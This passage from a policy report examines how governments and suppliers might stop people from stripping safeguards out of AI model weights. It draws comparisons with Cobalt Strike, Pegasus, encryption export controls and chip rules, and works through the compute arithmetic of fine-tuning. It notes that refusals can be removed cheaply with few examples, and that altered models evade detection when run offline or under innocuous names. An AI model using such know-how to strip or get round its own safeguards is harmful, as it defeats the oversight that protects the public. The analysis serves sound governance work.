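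Substitutes also weaken the supplier's position in contract negotiations. A customer that dislikes inspections or a ban on altering the model can compare the supplier's terms with those of a free model that has neither. Strict conditions are easiest to impose when the supplier's model is clearly better for the customer's purpose. They are also easier to impose when the customer cannot use Chinese models. A recent American defence law, for example, required the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and contractors that want government work may avoid them too.

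### Removal from hosting sites

If a government can't find the person who altered a model, it can pressure the companies that distribute it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that an American ban on dangerous open models could work this way. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

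MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who gives the usual reply that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding Americans from downloading them but not foreign criminals. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people evade the law. A ban would push dangerous models onto obscure criminal sites, where ordinary companies and casual users wouldn't go.

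Both arguments are partly right because they concern different people. Removal from the main sites would probably reduce casual use a good deal, but 10a Labs' finding that copies outlast deleted accounts suggests it would do less to stop determined users. A small altered model can run on a laptop and needs no hosting company after the download, while an altered version of Kimi K3 would need a great deal of computing power, which many people could get only by renting it. A duty on cloud companies would therefore be more effective against the largest models, which are also the most capable. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts remain a problem and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

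A hosting site would also need to know which models to remove. It can easily find a model described as "uncensored", but for one with an innocuous name, it would have to test whether the model was derived from the original and what it refuses to do. The site would also need a reason to act. The original developer can complain if the altered model breaks the original's licence, but often can't if that licence was permissive. In that case, only the site's own rules or a new law would give the site a reason to remove the model.

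Such a law would face strong opposition in the United States. The administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sharma doubts that a complete ban on downloads would be lawful and points out that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchases. A narrower rule against hosting models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards would affect far fewer legitimate users, and some of the signatories might accept it.

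### The European rule for modifiers

The European Union can sometimes hold the modifier directly responsible. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

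If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modifier would become a provider after using more than 10^25. A modifier often won't know the original figure. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't estimate it either should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

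The threshold is a proxy for a broader test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could arguably increase systemic risk a great deal while using almost no computing power. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and it says it will still assess cases individually, so a regulator could argue that such a change meets the broader test despite falling below the threshold. But the Commission deliberately set the threshold high to spare the many companies that adapt models for ordinary uses, and a company that relied on the published figure would have a good defence.

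Modifiers above the threshold have fairly little paperwork, since they must document only their changes and any new training data, not the whole model. But the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For a multinational, 3 per cent of turnover could easily exceed the gain from a breach.

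The rule also applies only to models on the European market. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service for customers or processes that affect people's rights. A hospital that used an altered model to help decide on treatment might therefore be covered, but a laboratory outside Europe that kept its altered model for its own research would not be.

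A law could instead focus on what the modification does. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it a crime to deal in AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, however little computing power the optimisation took. They suggest that governments start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers, and add duties for selected modifiers if these measures are not enough. Those modifiers might have to test their versions for new dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. They also warn that modifiers are numerous and scattered around the world, and that many know too little about the original model to judge the risks of changing it. A ban on knowingly removing safeguards would avoid that last problem, because the person responsible would know what they had done. It would need exceptions for safety researchers, who remove refusals to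 find out what a model can do.

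## Compliance with controls on copyable software

The results of arms monitoring may be a poor guide to model weights, because a customer can pass on a file and still keep it. But governments and companies have also tried to control software that people can copy. Recent examples include Cobalt Strike, a program for testing computer security, and Pegasus, a spyware system for governments. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

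### Cobalt Strike's vetted buyers

Companies often pay specialists to attack their networks so that weaknesses can be fixed before criminals find them. The program Cobalt Strike helps these testers control the computers they break into. Its owner, the American company Fortra, says the program "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", and tries to sell it only to security professionals.

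Fortra's checks resemble those of an export authority. The Commerce Department has classified Cobalt Strike as a controlled item, and Fortra reports every export sale to the government. It checks each export order against official lists of prohibited parties, considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for the program, and requires some customers to certify an end-use statement. The licensed program also puts a customer identifier in the files it generates. *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* recounts that Microsoft once tried to buy a copy to help its investigators, but Fortra refused.

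Criminals got Cobalt Strike anyway, downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. The legal version comes with free training guides and videos, so using it for crime takes little skill or money. In 2020 someone posted what appeared to be the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub, and others copied it hundreds of times, according to Security Affairs' *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online*. Fortra and Microsoft later analysed about 50,000 distinct unlicensed copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the types of ransomware associated with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

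A rival program, Brute Ratel, had similar trouble. SANS's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* describes reports that some criminals set up sham American companies to get through the developer's vetting. The developer could revoke their licences, until a cracked version began to circulate that anyone could use without one.

Vetting can keep the number of bad customers low, but a single leaked copy can supply everyone who was not approved. Suppose a supplier has 40 customers and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the product in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but it would be a good security record for most companies.

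### Why investigators could find the servers

Cobalt Strike's two main parts are a control server, run by the attacker, and a small program on each infected computer that contacts the server for instructions. The server has to accept connections from the victims' computers, usually over the public internet, so investigators can connect to it too. Rodel Finones, a Microsoft engineer, built a program that connected to every active public Cobalt Strike server, first on Microsoft's own cloud and then across the internet.

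Honest testers run such servers too, so the investigators also had to tell authorised servers from unauthorised ones. Fortra gave Microsoft a list of more than 200 illegitimate "watermarks" (identifying marks) that it had linked to 3,500 unauthorised servers.

Seizing a server was possible because its operator depended on legitimate businesses. A server needs an internet address, usually from a hosting company, and often a domain name from a registry. A court can order those businesses to act even if nobody knows who the criminal is. Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a health-sector association for sharing information about cyberattacks, sued 16 unnamed groups for breaking copyright law and the software's terms of service. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the plaintiffs to disrupt the groups' servers and domains.

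Within 24 hours they had seized all the malicious .com and .net domains. Microsoft redirected 153 domains to its own computers, so that infected machines contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals. It also sent notices asking hosting companies and others to take down more than 1,900 internet addresses.

### What the takedowns achieved

When the operation began, investigators were detecting nearly a thousand unlicensed servers a day. Within months that number had fallen 25 per cent worldwide and 50 per cent in the United States. The number of infected addresses contacting the seized domains fell by about two-thirds. Some operators responded by moving their servers to China and Russia.

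Police forces followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency. In one week they acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of that week, 593 of these (86 per cent) had gone offline. In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed had dropped by 80 per cent in two years. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

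Independent half-yearly figures from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, look much less encouraging until 2026. The table combines its *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) with its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Sliver is an open-source program with a similar purpose.

| Control servers identified | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
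| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

The number of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12 per cent in the half-year after Operation Morpheus, and again in the next one. This is hard to square with Fortra's 80 per cent, but the two organisations measure different things. Spamhaus adds up all the servers it identifies over six months, so the total depends on how often criminals replace them:

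servers counted = servers running at one time × days in the period ÷ days each server lasts.

If 100 servers are running at any time and each lasts 10 days, about 1,800 will appear in 180 days. If takedowns halve both the number running and the time each lasts, the total is still 1,800, even though the criminals have lost half their capacity. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike servers lasted a median of 5 days and an average of 11.2, so turnover could explain part of the discrepancy. But Fortra didn't explain how it reached its figure, and it has an interest in a good result.

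The 68 per cent fall in Cobalt Strike servers in early 2026 is the largest since Spamhaus began tracking the program. Spamhaus doesn't know whether takedowns caused it or criminals changed their methods. Its count of all malicious control servers also fell that half-year, by 30 per cent. Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so some criminals probably switched to Sliver. Nobody vets Sliver's users, and no supplier can revoke their licences.

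Other evidence suggests that the effects were limited. Recorded Future judged in its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) that police action against malicious servers often had only a temporary effect. The company's *2025 Year in Review* reported that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the detected servers running tools of this kind. Cobalt Strike's share had fallen, partly because rival tools were growing and partly because Recorded Future had started looking for more of them.

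Fortra can also withhold new versions. Security Affairs reports that Google researchers found the unlicensed copies in use were typically at least one release behind. Criminals evidently did a great deal of damage with old versions, so withholding new ones inconvenienced them but did not stop them.

Fortra can't immediately switch off an installed copy, even a paying customer's. In December 2026 it revoked every current licence key after a security incident at the company. *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026) explains that a new version rejects the old keys, but existing installations will keep working until their licences expire. Expiry gives the supplier some delayed control. An ordinary weights file has no expiry date, and a customer could run the weights with different software if the supplier's software stopped working.

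### Pegasus and its authorised buyers

Pegasus can secretly take over a phone and read what is on it. Its developer, the Israeli company NSO Group, sells it only to states and their agencies, and each export needs a government licence. The company's 2021 *NSO Transparency Report* names export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus, and says that the company had turned down more than $300 million in possible sales after human rights reviews.

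NSO Group says its contracts require customers to use Pegasus "only for the prevention or investigation of crimes and terrorism" and to report any potential misuse immediately. The company can suspend or end the service if customers break the terms. Its lawyers told reporters that it had shut down customers' systems several times for confirmed misuse, according to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*. Court documents made public in 2024 put the number of disconnected customers at ten.

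Far less spyware seems to have leaked than Cobalt Strike. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. NSO found out from the prospective buyer. A stolen copy would probably have lost its value fairly soon anyway, because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware uses, and a thief would have had to find new ones.

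The main problem with Pegasus was abuse by governments that bought it legally. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* reports that in 2021 reporters obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers selected by NSO's customers in at least ten countries. A number on the list doesn't prove that anyone infected the phone, but the reporters documented many cases in which governments had used Pegasus against journalists, dissidents and human rights defenders. The abuse continued after the scandal. In February 2025, according to The Record, Amnesty International found that someone had targeted two Serbian journalists with Pegasus, its third such finding in Serbia in two years.

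NSO could disconnect these customers, but only if it learned of the abuse and was willing to lose the business. The company has long said that it doesn't see whom its customers target, so it has to investigate after a complaint. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, notes that NSO's latest report, unlike earlier ones, omits the number of customers rejected, investigated, suspended or cut off.

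Outsiders uncovered most of the known abuse. Pegasus can leave traces on a victim's phone for specialists to examine. Attacks can also be detected on their way to the phone, as in 2019, when WhatsApp detected attacks sent through its service to about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued NSO, and in May 2025 a US jury awarded it more than $167 million. Amnesty International, in *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a "momentous win"* (2025), hoped the result would deter the whole industry. That October, the trial judge cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

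Pegasus is most like a hosted AI model, because the customer depends on the supplier's continuing service. Unlike NSO, an AI company that hosts its model can see customers' requests, so it doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. But it might be just as reluctant as NSO to cut off a government that pays well.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies generally needed a State Department licence to export it, but could fairly easily get permission to export a weakened version. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Mass-market exports were usually limited to 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. The 128-bit keys available to Americans allowed roughly 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying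 possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Strong encryption was already available for free outside the United States. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in June 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Nobody had vetted the users, and Zimmermann had no way to recall the program. The federal government spent about three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

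Publishers also got around the rules by printing encryption source code, which the government controlled on a disk but not in a book. MIT Press published PGP's source code this way in 1995. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

Large companies obeyed the controls. Netscape, for example, made a version of its web browser with weaker encryption for foreign customers. But an Australian programmer then wrote Fortify, a small free program that enabled full-strength encryption in the export browser. This is probably the closest precedent for removing a model's safeguards, because the supplier had limited the product before delivery and users removed the limit on their own computers.

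The United States relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In May 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department allowed people to publish encryption source code online without a licence or prior review if they told the government where it was. Published model weights now get similarly lenient treatment under the general exemption for published material.

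The difficulty of stopping copies was only one reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shopping and banking also needed strong encryption. The benefits of letting it spread were therefore large and obvious, which may not be true of a model that helps people make weapons.

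Another reason not to apply the encryption precedent too directly is that leading AI models are harder to recreate than encryption programs. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, so encryption would have spread despite the controls even if nobody had copied PGP. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and few organisations can do it. Preventing its weights from leaking could therefore delay others much more than the encryption rules did, but only until the weights are public.

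### What an altered model lacks

The table compares the features that could have helped enforcement in these cases with those of a modified model that someone runs on their own computers.

| | Unlicensed Cobalt Strike | Pegasus | PGP | Altered model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the supplier's service | No | Yes | No | No |
| What outsiders can detect | Control servers | Traces on phones and in messaging services | Encrypted messages | Usually nothing |
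| Need for updates | Some | Strong | Little | Depends on the use |

A live connection gave NSO the most direct power, since it could end a customer's service without finding or seizing anything. Hosted models have such a connection, but licensed weights don't unless the supplier delivers them in sealed form.

The Cobalt Strike takedowns depended on visible servers, but a person can get advice from an altered model on a computer disconnected from the internet. Investigators could more easily find a holder who sold access online or carelessly left the model open to the internet, but a careful laboratory would do neither.

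A hacker who uses an altered model leaves traces on the victim's network. These may reveal the attack, but they usually won't show which model helped plan it or whether anyone had altered that model. With Cobalt Strike, by contrast, the investigators were looking for the controlled program itself.

How much a recipient needs updates depends on what they want the model for. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as software companies fix the flaws it can find, so a hacker has some reason to want the supplier's next version. Chemistry changes much more slowly, so a model that gives good advice on making a poison this year will give equally good advice in five years.

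Licensed weights combine the hardest problems of the two commercial cases. As with Pegasus, the worry is partly about authorised customers, and taking down unlicensed copies would not affect them. As with Cobalt Strike, the product keeps working without the supplier's help. If a licensed copy leaks, the supplier can ask websites to remove it, and experience with Cobalt Strike suggests that persistent requests would make the leaked copy harder to get.

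Persistent enforcement also depends on someone having a reason to pay for it. Hospitals could see the damage from Cobalt Strike, so their association joined the lawsuit, and Microsoft had customers to protect. But the harm from a privately altered model might stay invisible until someone used its advice, and even then the victims might never learn that a model was involved.

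## Monitoring the chips used for modification

Nobody can watch every copy of a model file, but the chips that train and run models are expensive physical goods. Smuggling a chip from Malaysia into China leaves one fewer chip in Malaysia. Controls on chips therefore resemble ordinary arms monitoring more closely than controls on weights do. They could help limit downstream modification only if removing a model's safeguards takes enough computing power for a government or a cloud company to notice.

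### The January 2026 licence conditions

The United States has required licences for certain advanced AI chips going to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licence terms a month later. Officials had previously refused such exports to China and Macau by default. They now decide case by case for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, provided the chips come directly from the United States.

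The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use. It must also show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau in a given product is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in that product. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips over the internet. The exporter gives the bureau a description of this screening and the site's physical security, along with a list of intended remote users who have links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

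Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, or a representative sample of them, to confirm that they are no faster than the application claims. This helps catch an exporter who mislabels a better chip, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

One condition applies directly to model weights. A buyer that rents out computing power must not transfer weights trained on the chips to an undisclosed user, or without the bureau's authorisation. In effect, this attaches a retransfer clause for weights to a sale of hardware. It might cover a derivative model, although the rule doesn't specify whether a few minutes of fine-tuning counts as training. The condition doesn't restrict what the training does to the model, so a Chinese company could remove the refusals from a downloaded model and still comply if it kept the result to itself.

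The bureau says it will routinely verify these certifications. It has had trouble completing its existing checks in China, so exporters and buyers may reasonably doubt how often it will verify certifications.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

A Chinese company can rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to avoid the existing controls. (The administration uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also removed the unenforced entry for model weights.

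An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000, so a data centre would need to supply more than 570 of them to cross the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571).

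The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing 1,000 chips between two buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already supplied these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion through those countries too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

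Both parts of the rule depend mainly on who the customer is, where the chips are and how much computing power is involved. The data-centre control makes an exception for recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, so somebody has to know what the customer is doing to apply that exception. For most other work, the rule doesn't distinguish between training a translation system and teaching a model to help with poisons. The data-centre control doesn't cover a German company that removes a model's safeguards on rented chips.

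### Smuggled servers

The criminal case over servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, shows how badly chip monitoring can fail. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the end user. A logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The department says servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

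The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, a camera recorded people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

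Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

If the allegations are correct, auditors counted stickers and boxes without checking that the computers worked. They could probably have discovered the dummy computers by switching on a few at random. Similar checks on models wouldn't catch a customer who shows inspectors an unaltered copy.

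Other buyers should have looked suspicious much earlier. In a Tampa case described by EconoTimes, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors say a Houston warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand. In Los Angeles, prosecutors described shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, because exports to those countries didn't need licences at the time. The November rule addresses this route. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to use Thailand in the same way.

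These cases give only a minimum for the scale of smuggling. In October 2026, according to Constantin, prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. Together with the $510 million in the Super Micro case, the alleged diversions in these two prosecutions total over $800 million. Taiwanese prosecutors separately allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China. Undetected shipments would add an unknown amount to these figures, and a jury might reject some of the allegations.

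Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He admitted it to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, while maintaining that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips leak through "our customers’ customers’ customer". Nvidia sells chips that other companies put into computers, which may sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them.

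Huang also described an incomplete inspection that was still useful. Nvidia tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. A contract that treats a refused inspection as a breach would let a supplier of licensed weights cut off a customer in the same way.

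### Chips that report where they are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make diversion easier to detect. Exporters would need some way to verify whether advanced chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it came online.

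A chip's owner could tamper with it so that it reports a false location, but timing its replies makes this harder. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it within 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a busy network could also have caused the delay. The method also works only if nobody has extracted the secret key and put it in another device.

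In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked. Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers monitor chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Foster's account and this tool make it hard to believe that tracking is outright infeasible, although a tool for cooperative customers doesn't have to withstand smugglers' attempts to evade it.

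The bill might produce something weaker than location signals. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because companies can otherwise move the evidence. The alleged events on the eve of the Super Micro inspection support this argument. The committee's version also gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

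The bill's prospects have improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman now supports a group of chip bills that members want in the year-end defence package. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect.

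Location reporting could have exposed the Super Micro scheme quickly, because the missing servers would either have reported from China or stopped reporting. But a location signal doesn't show what a chip is doing. A hospital's server in Munich would send the same signal whether its engineers were summarising medical notes or removing a model's refusals.

### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

The computing power needed for training is easy to estimate. For each token of training text, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how each weight should change. Total training operations are therefore roughly

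6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of fine-tuning text, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

A modern data-centre chip might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second on this work, well below its advertised maximum. At that rate, the job would take 10,500 seconds, or roughly three hours. Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, the job would cost about $9.

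Ten million tokens is also a generous estimate. Fifty examples of 500 tokens each, repeated four times, come to 100,000 tokens, which the same chip could process in less than two minutes. Earlier experiments removed refusals with 50 or fewer examples, although removing them thoroughly might take more.

The next table compares jobs of different sizes. The last column uses 571 chips, roughly the November rule's threshold, and assumes the work divides perfectly among them.

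| Job | Operations | One chip | 571 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 100,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10^16 | under 2 minutes | under 1 second |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3 hours | 18 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 42 hours | 4 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 33 years | 3 weeks |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 7,900 years | 14 years |

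The threshold is a sensible limit on training new frontier models, since a company that stayed below it would need well over a decade to reach 10^26 operations. But it is useless as a limit on removing safeguards, because the three-hour job takes about 24 million times fewer operations than that. No government could lower the threshold nearly that far without licensing almost every computer that runs AI.

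A threshold set relative to the original training compute would also miss the fine-tuning job. If the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The European rule for modifiers uses a threshold of one third, which here would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or 500,000 times as many as the fine-tuning job needs.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than speed. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 of the 141 gigabytes on an H200. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store the proposed changes and a running record of earlier ones, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes. Eight H200s would barely hold that, so the job might need more. Spreading it over 16 would shorten it to about 11 minutes if coordinating the chips took no extra time, but it would still use about three chip-hours.

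Other methods need much less memory. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged takes little more memory than running the model. Compressing the original weights to four bits per parameter shrinks them to 35 gigabytes, so the whole job can fit on one chip. For a model with a trillion parameters, the compressed weights alone would take 500 gigabytes and need at least four H200s.

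Anyone able to run such a model at a useful speed already has most of this equipment. A customer with one eight-chip server has about 70,000 chip-hours available in a year, and a three-hour job on one chip would use roughly 0.004 per cent of them. The same job would take little more than a day on a chip a tenth as fast. Someone who downloads a model that another person has already altered does not need to fine-tune it.

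### What chip controls can affect

Controls on chips can still make some modifications harder. Adding a substantial new ability may take far more text than removing refusals. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 571 chips about three weeks, long enough for a data centre's operator to notice and ask questions. A laboratory without that many chips would have to smuggle them, rent them or wait. The controls matter most for turning a general model into a specialised military or scientific one, if the necessary data exists.

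Serving an altered model to the public can also take a lot of hardware. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a million people each use 10,000 tokens a day. A 70-billion-parameter model would then need

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.4 × 10^21 operations a day.

At the same speed as before, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the service would need about 40 chips. Generating text usually uses chips much less efficiently than training does, so the service could need several times as many, but the number might still fall below the November threshold. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about 580 chips even by this optimistic calculation, though many very large models would need fewer because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Chip controls would therefore mostly affect large services built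 on the biggest models and have little effect on a small group using an altered model for its own work.

These limits apply to both open and licensed weights, although a supplier of licensed weights can at least require its customer to name the data centres it uses, and can ask about a sudden increase in chips. A supplier of hosted access already controls the chips, so it doesn't need a government to track them.

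### What a cloud company could notice

Even for a small job, a cloud company has records of who paid for the chips, how many they used and for how long. It can often see network traffic and how busy the chips were, which may be enough to distinguish training from ordinary use. But the three-hour job takes no more computing power than answering requests totaling 30 million tokens, or one day's use by 3,000 of the people in the example above.

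Usage records would be a poor way to identify harmful fine-tuning jobs, because harmless ones can use the same program, chips and amount of time. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which 100 remove safeguards. Its software flags 90 of those 100, but also 5 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 2 per cent of the 5,085 flagged jobs would be ones that remove safeguards. These figures are invented, and the assumed detection rate of 90 per cent is probably far too high.

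The difference lies in the training data and the finished model, so the company would have to examine at least one of them. In the example, staff or software would look through the data of about 5,000 innocent customers every month, which could include patients' records, legal correspondence or unpublished research. Encrypting the data on its way to the data centre wouldn't keep it private from the company, because ordinary training requires decrypting it, and a company required to inspect it would need access at that point.

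A cloud company could test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests, which is less intrusive than reading the customer's fine-tuning data. This is fairly easy when the company manages the fine-tuning. When it only rents out bare machines, the customer controls the software, and the company would have to enter the customer's system or demand a copy of the modified model. A bank might then buy its own server, which would leave the cloud company with nothing to inspect. Someone trying to hide an alteration could do the same, or use a provider in another country.

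It would be more proportionate for cloud companies to verify customers' identities, keep basic usage records and examine the contents of a job only when there is a specific reason. If a leaked model carried customer 17's planted mark, for example, investigators could ask a court for that customer's rental records from the weeks before the model appeared, which might show which account did the work. The records would rarely prevent the modification, but they would help investigators without requiring the cloud company to read everyone's training data.

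## Supplying a model without handing over usable weights

A company that hosts its own model can see much more of what customers do with it than a cloud company that only rents out machines. A supplier can also deliver encrypted weights that run on the customer's premises but that the customer can't read. Inspectors have much less need to search for hidden copies under either arrangement.

### Testing a model that a customer has fine-tuned

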